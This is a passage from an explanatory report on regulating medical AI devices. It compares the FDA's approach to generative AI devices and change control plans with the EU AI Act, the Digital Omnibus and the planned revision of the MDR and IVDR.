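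The other scale measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In an FDA example reported by MedTech Dive, one autonomous device prescribes antibiotics for strep throat and another starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. They are equally independent, but the second carries far more risk because a mistake with the stroke drug can cause a fatal bleed.

Label wording alone would not determine a product's category. Software that tells a patient to stop taking a drug is not merely informative, even if it adds "talk to your doctor." According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA may also assign a higher level of consequences to some non-directive functions, because users often cannot check the basis for the output.

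The FDA is considering an approach to review before sale that is modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of its medical knowledge and safety. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for instance through a prospective study or by running the software in a hospital without letting it affect care. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not just the underlying model, which often comes from another company. That company could voluntarily file confidential information about its model with the FDA for device makers to cite in their applications.

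The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade in guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to make it. It is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies are exempt from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. The trade makes sense only if monitoring would detect harm quickly and the FDA could then act on it, but the agency's legal powers are least certain at that stage.

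Covington notes that the FDA does not say which generative products count as devices, how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would require, or how the scales relate to classes I, II and III.

### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI model developers, supports using the two scales to guide how much evidence a product needs. It does not want them to determine a device's class or its route to market, which it says existing law already governs. This would suit its members, because a high score could not then push a product into a stricter pathway. The Chamber is right about the law, though, because a discussion paper cannot change the classes set by statute.

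The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would place the same product at the same level. It warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around them. A symptom checker can do harm by sending people to hospital unnecessarily or by keeping away those who need to go, and the Chamber wants the FDA to count both kinds of error. It also dislikes the comparison with doctors' qualifications and would rather test a device on each task it is meant to perform. This is safer because a model can do well in a medical exam and still handle a particular task badly.

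Groups representing the doctors and hospitals that use the devices asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The groups also have an interest in keeping the cost and blame away from doctors and hospitals. The FDA's paper already makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with a possible role for hospitals. Some such role seems unavoidable, because manufacturers know the model but need hospitals to tell them what happened to patients.

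The disagreement over the FDA's powers began before the paper and continued after it. After an advisory committee meeting in November 2024, AdvaMed said the agency could already regulate generative AI adequately. The American College of Radiology, whose members work in the field with the most AI devices, said the pathways needed updating (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

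Some critics are more worried about products the FDA does not regulate. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health.

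### Gottlieb's proposal for academic hospitals

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has proposed a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these models should be regulated without having to meet the rules for commercial devices, and he wants Congress to write the framework. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises his article in *JAMA Health Forum*. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

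There is a good case for treating such hospitals differently, because a hospital that builds a model for its own patients can test it on them, follow their outcomes and correct the model when it fails. This is much harder for a company that sells to hundreds of hospitals. Owens says academic centres such as hers already examine AI tools closely.

But the people judging the model would be colleagues of its builders, and the Epic Sepsis Model's weaknesses became clear only when outsiders tested it. Congress would therefore need to require some independent checking. It would also have to decide what happens when one hospital shares its model with another, whose patients and scanners may differ.

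## What the European Union did after 2021

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It entered into force on 1 August of that year, but its duties for medical devices have not yet begun. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but in July 2026 legislators postponed them to 2 August 2028. Until then, companies that sell medical AI in Europe mainly have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or its counterpart for in vitro diagnostics (IVDR).

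### Which devices are high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and Article 6(1) relies on device law to decide which medical products these are. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product. Section A includes the MDR and the IVDR, under which notified bodies carry out the assessment. Medical AI in class IIa or above is therefore high-risk, while class I software that its manufacturer certifies alone generally is not.

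Aidoc's bleeding detector, BriefCase, would be high-risk whichever class an assessor might choose for it. The status of software that a hospital builds for its own patients is less clear. The MDR exempts such devices from much of the normal procedure, and Semedo and colleagues found uncertainty in the research literature about how this exemption fits with the AI Act.

### Bias

Article 10 of the Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and suited to the places where hospitals will use the system. Developers must look for biases that could endanger health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. A company that trained its software only on American scans would have to consider whether the software works equally well in Portugal.

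Like the draft, the Act sets no limit on how much accuracy may differ between groups. Semedo and colleagues write that there are also no standard criteria for judging whether data are representative, and that manufacturers and notified bodies generally do not understand where bias comes from. Assessments of bias will therefore depend largely on the individual assessor.

To measure bias, a developer also needs data on patients' characteristics, such as health and ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, adds Article 4a, which lets developers of high-risk systems use these data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias.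 The original Act already gave developers a similar permission, and the Omnibus extends it to organisations that use the systems. A hospital that suspects its software misses more tumours in one ethnic group could check this against its own records, although the article does not require it to.

### Transparency and the Eudamed database

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions that help its users interpret the results. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known limits, how staff should oversee it and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. They must also list any changes the manufacturer planned at the first assessment.

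These instructions go to the hospital, but the public can consult Eudamed, the Commission's device database. Only authorities could use it when Muehlematter and colleagues counted Europe's AI devices in 2020. In November 2025, the Commission made four of the database's six modules compulsory from 28 May 2026, and anyone can now search the entries on devices and certificates.

This helps people who already know which product they are looking for. But Semedo and colleagues point out that manufacturers do not have to state in Eudamed that a device contains AI. The database also gives the main clinical results only for implants and class III devices, and hardly any AI devices were in class III in the 2020 count. The AI Act will have its own database, but the duty to register covers the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and not products that are high-risk only because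 of device law. Europe therefore still has no equivalent of the FDA's count of authorised AI devices.

### Retraining the clot detector in Europe

If the company that retrained its clot detector for a new scanner also sells it in Europe, Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when the retraining is a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the company did not plan at the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) also keeps the draft's exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, which covers planned changes that are described in the technical documentation.

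The clot detector is a locked algorithm, so the passage on continued learning may not apply to it, but the general definition already excludes planned changes. If the original application described retraining for new scanners, the company could release the new version without another assessment under the AI Act. Without such a plan, the company would have to determine whether retraining affected compliance, for instance with the Act's accuracy requirement. If it wanted the software to find tumours, it would need a new assessment because the purpose would be different.

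The MDR has no matching exception for planned changes. A manufacturer must inform its notified body of substantial changes to its quality management system or range of devices. For the highest-risk devices, it also needs approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. The manufacturer could therefore satisfy Article 43(4) and still have to wait for its notified body under the MDR, whereas in the United States one authorised change control plan (PCCP) is enough. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the European position as "limited pre-authorization for adaptation".

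European law is also still vague about what a plan must contain. The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of how the system will remain compliant, but it does not mention pass marks or separate test data, which the FDA's guidance covers. Technical standards could supply these details, but Semedo and colleagues report that no harmonised standards exist yet for AI medical devices, and they name change management as one of the gaps.

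### One assessment for two laws

As in the draft, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during the MDR assessment. The company can use one set of technical documentation and one quality management system for both regulations. If the clot detector's risk analysis already covers missed clots, the company might add weaker performance in one group of patients and deliberate tampering with scans.

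The Medical Device Coordination Group recommends this approach in MDCG 2025-6, its guidance on the two laws. According to Lee and colleagues, the guidance treats the laws as complementary and applying at the same time, and encourages companies to integrate the work instead of running parallel systems.

The plan requires notified bodies with the authority to assess AI. Under certain conditions, the Omnibus allows those that already assess devices to assess AI for 18 months from its entry into force, until January 2028. It also lets them apply once for authority under both laws. A notified body without its new designation by January 2028 would lose the power to assess AI about six months before the duties begin.

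### Does the AI Act duplicate the device rules?

Under the MDR, the manufacturer of software that helps pathologists detect cancer must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the trade association MedTech Europe argues that a separate conformity pathway for the software's AI would repeat all this without adding a meaningful safety check. It makes the same point about glucose monitors that contain AI, where the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device.

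The European Parliament and Council answer in the Omnibus that the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. They say the Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them".

The Act duplicates some of device law, but it does not create the separate pathway that MedTech Europe describes, since one notified body assesses compliance with both laws together. The Omnibus's new power to switch off AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection would be unnecessary if there were no duplication. The overlap is largest in risk management and monitoring after sale, and smallest for bias, which the MDR does not explicitly cover.

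Semedo and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how researchers see the problem. In February 2026 they searched four databases and found 4,110 records, including 1,495 duplicates. They kept 70 studies, from which they extracted 261 challenges and 113 recommendations. They sorted these into five areas and ranked the areas by number of entries and number of articles, weighted equally. The regulatory framework ranked first, with challenges in 62 of the 70 studies. Data issues appeared in 45, as did accountability and ethics.

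Studies in the review report that overlapping rules slow development and significantly increase costs, especially for startups and other small companies. They also say the MDR and the AI Act differ in their approaches to risk management and surveillance after sale. The ranking shows which problems researchers write about most, not which cost the most or do the most harm to patients. Nearly nine in ten of the studies had an author at a university, and all 70 came out before companies had to comply with the AI Act's device duties, so the reported burden is partly a forecast.

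### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Medical devices were a main point of dispute in the negotiations. The Commission wanted to keep the AI Act's requirements for these devices but delay when they took effect. Parliament wanted to move the MDR and IVDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products under Section B, and each sector's own law is supposed to incorporate the Act's requirements. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the AI Act and the device regulations to apply in parallel, and MedTech Europe reported that the Council's position prevailed.

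In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), Health Action International, a nonprofit that works on medicines policy, had warned against Parliament's plan. It argued that devices would still be called "high-risk" but would lose the meaningful duties that go with the label. It did not think that copying the AI Act's requirements into the device regulations would close the gap. MedTech Europe replied that the move would not reduce oversight. Which of them is right depends on how fully the device regulations would reproduce the duties. That question remained open because the final Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

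The European Union postponed the compliance date to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III.

By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because a product law already offers equal or better protection. These limits may not lower the overall level of protection. Taylor Wessing advises that manufacturers must plan for both laws in full until the Commission acts. Guidelines on how to combine the two laws are due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring after sale is due a month later.

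The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI feature that only makes a device more convenient or efficient will count as one only if its failure would endanger someone. The narrower definition could exclude, for example, a program that plans a scanner's maintenance. The change does not help the maker of a clot detector, because that software is itself the medical device.

Under a grace period, a company may keep selling a product that was on the market by a cut-off date without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason not to update old software. If retraining the clot detector to fix the problem with the new scanner counts as a significant design change, the company would have to bring the whole product into line with the AI Act, which would cost more than keeping the version that misses more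 clots.

### The planned revision of the MDR and IVDR

The dispute is now about the device regulations themselves. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed to simplify both regulations, after an evaluation found that weaknesses in the rules were reducing the supply of devices and hindering innovation. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the main changes, including looser classification for some devices, special pathways for breakthrough products and more predictable timetables at notified bodies. The proposal would also end fixed five-year recertification, whereas the Cambridge chapter suggested automatic expiry.

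Taylor Wessing reports that the proposal would make the device regulations the main framework for devices and limit the AI Act's role, with notified bodies checking AI-specific requirements as part of the ordinary assessment. If looser classification moved software down to class I, that software would usually no longer need a notified body and so would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

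The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the proposal in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. Parliament's public health committee approved its own version on 3 December 2026. That version largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German association TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include testing organisations that earn money from such checks.

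None of this is law yet, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. A manufacturer preparing for August 2028 therefore cannot be sure which law will set its AI duties.

### American agility and European accountability

Lee and colleagues trace the differences between the two systems to their legal traditions. They argue that the United States follows the common-law habit of adjusting as evidence comes in. PCCPs permit limited updates, and data from everyday use show whether the updates work. They see the EU as following the civil-law habit of setting out duties in advance, and cite as an example the revised Product Liability Directive, under which a court may presume a product was defective if the manufacturer cannot show adequate documentation or monitoring. They conclude that American patients get improvements sooner but face more risk if a device deteriorates unnoticed,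 while Europe offers more predictability but may keep outdated models in use.

The history of the market does not fit this explanation well. Most of the AI devices that Muehlematter and colleagues found in both markets had reached Europe first, and manufacturers could themselves certify many of the European devices. Europe had the same legal traditions then, and it became stricter because it passed new legislation.

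The American approach is flexible, but it also imposes requirements in advance, since a company can use a PCCP only after the FDA has authorised it. The MDR obliges manufacturers to collect and evaluate data on how their devices perform in everyday use after sale, whereas the FDA mostly just recommends this. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the American approach works best in well-resourced hospitals, because others may lack the data and staff to notice a decline in a device's performance.

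Much of Europe's accountability law does not apply yet. The AI Act's duties for devices will not apply for almost two years, and the liability directive covers only products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The contrast between the United States and Europe is most accurate for planned updates, where an American company can get a clear answer in advance and a European one often cannot.

Lee and colleagues want the United States and the EU to adopt a common list of software changes: recalibration, retraining within the same architecture, and a new architecture. Each type would have its own tests and rules for notifying the regulator. Every update would come with a standard file that includes results for patient subgroups, and both sides would set similar minimum requirements for monitoring. One set of test results for the retrained clot detector might then satisfy both the FDA and a notified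 body. The list would also need to account for medical consequences, because a technically small change can be dangerous. Raising the score at which the detector reports a clot takes no retraining, but it could make the software miss more clots than switching to a new model would.
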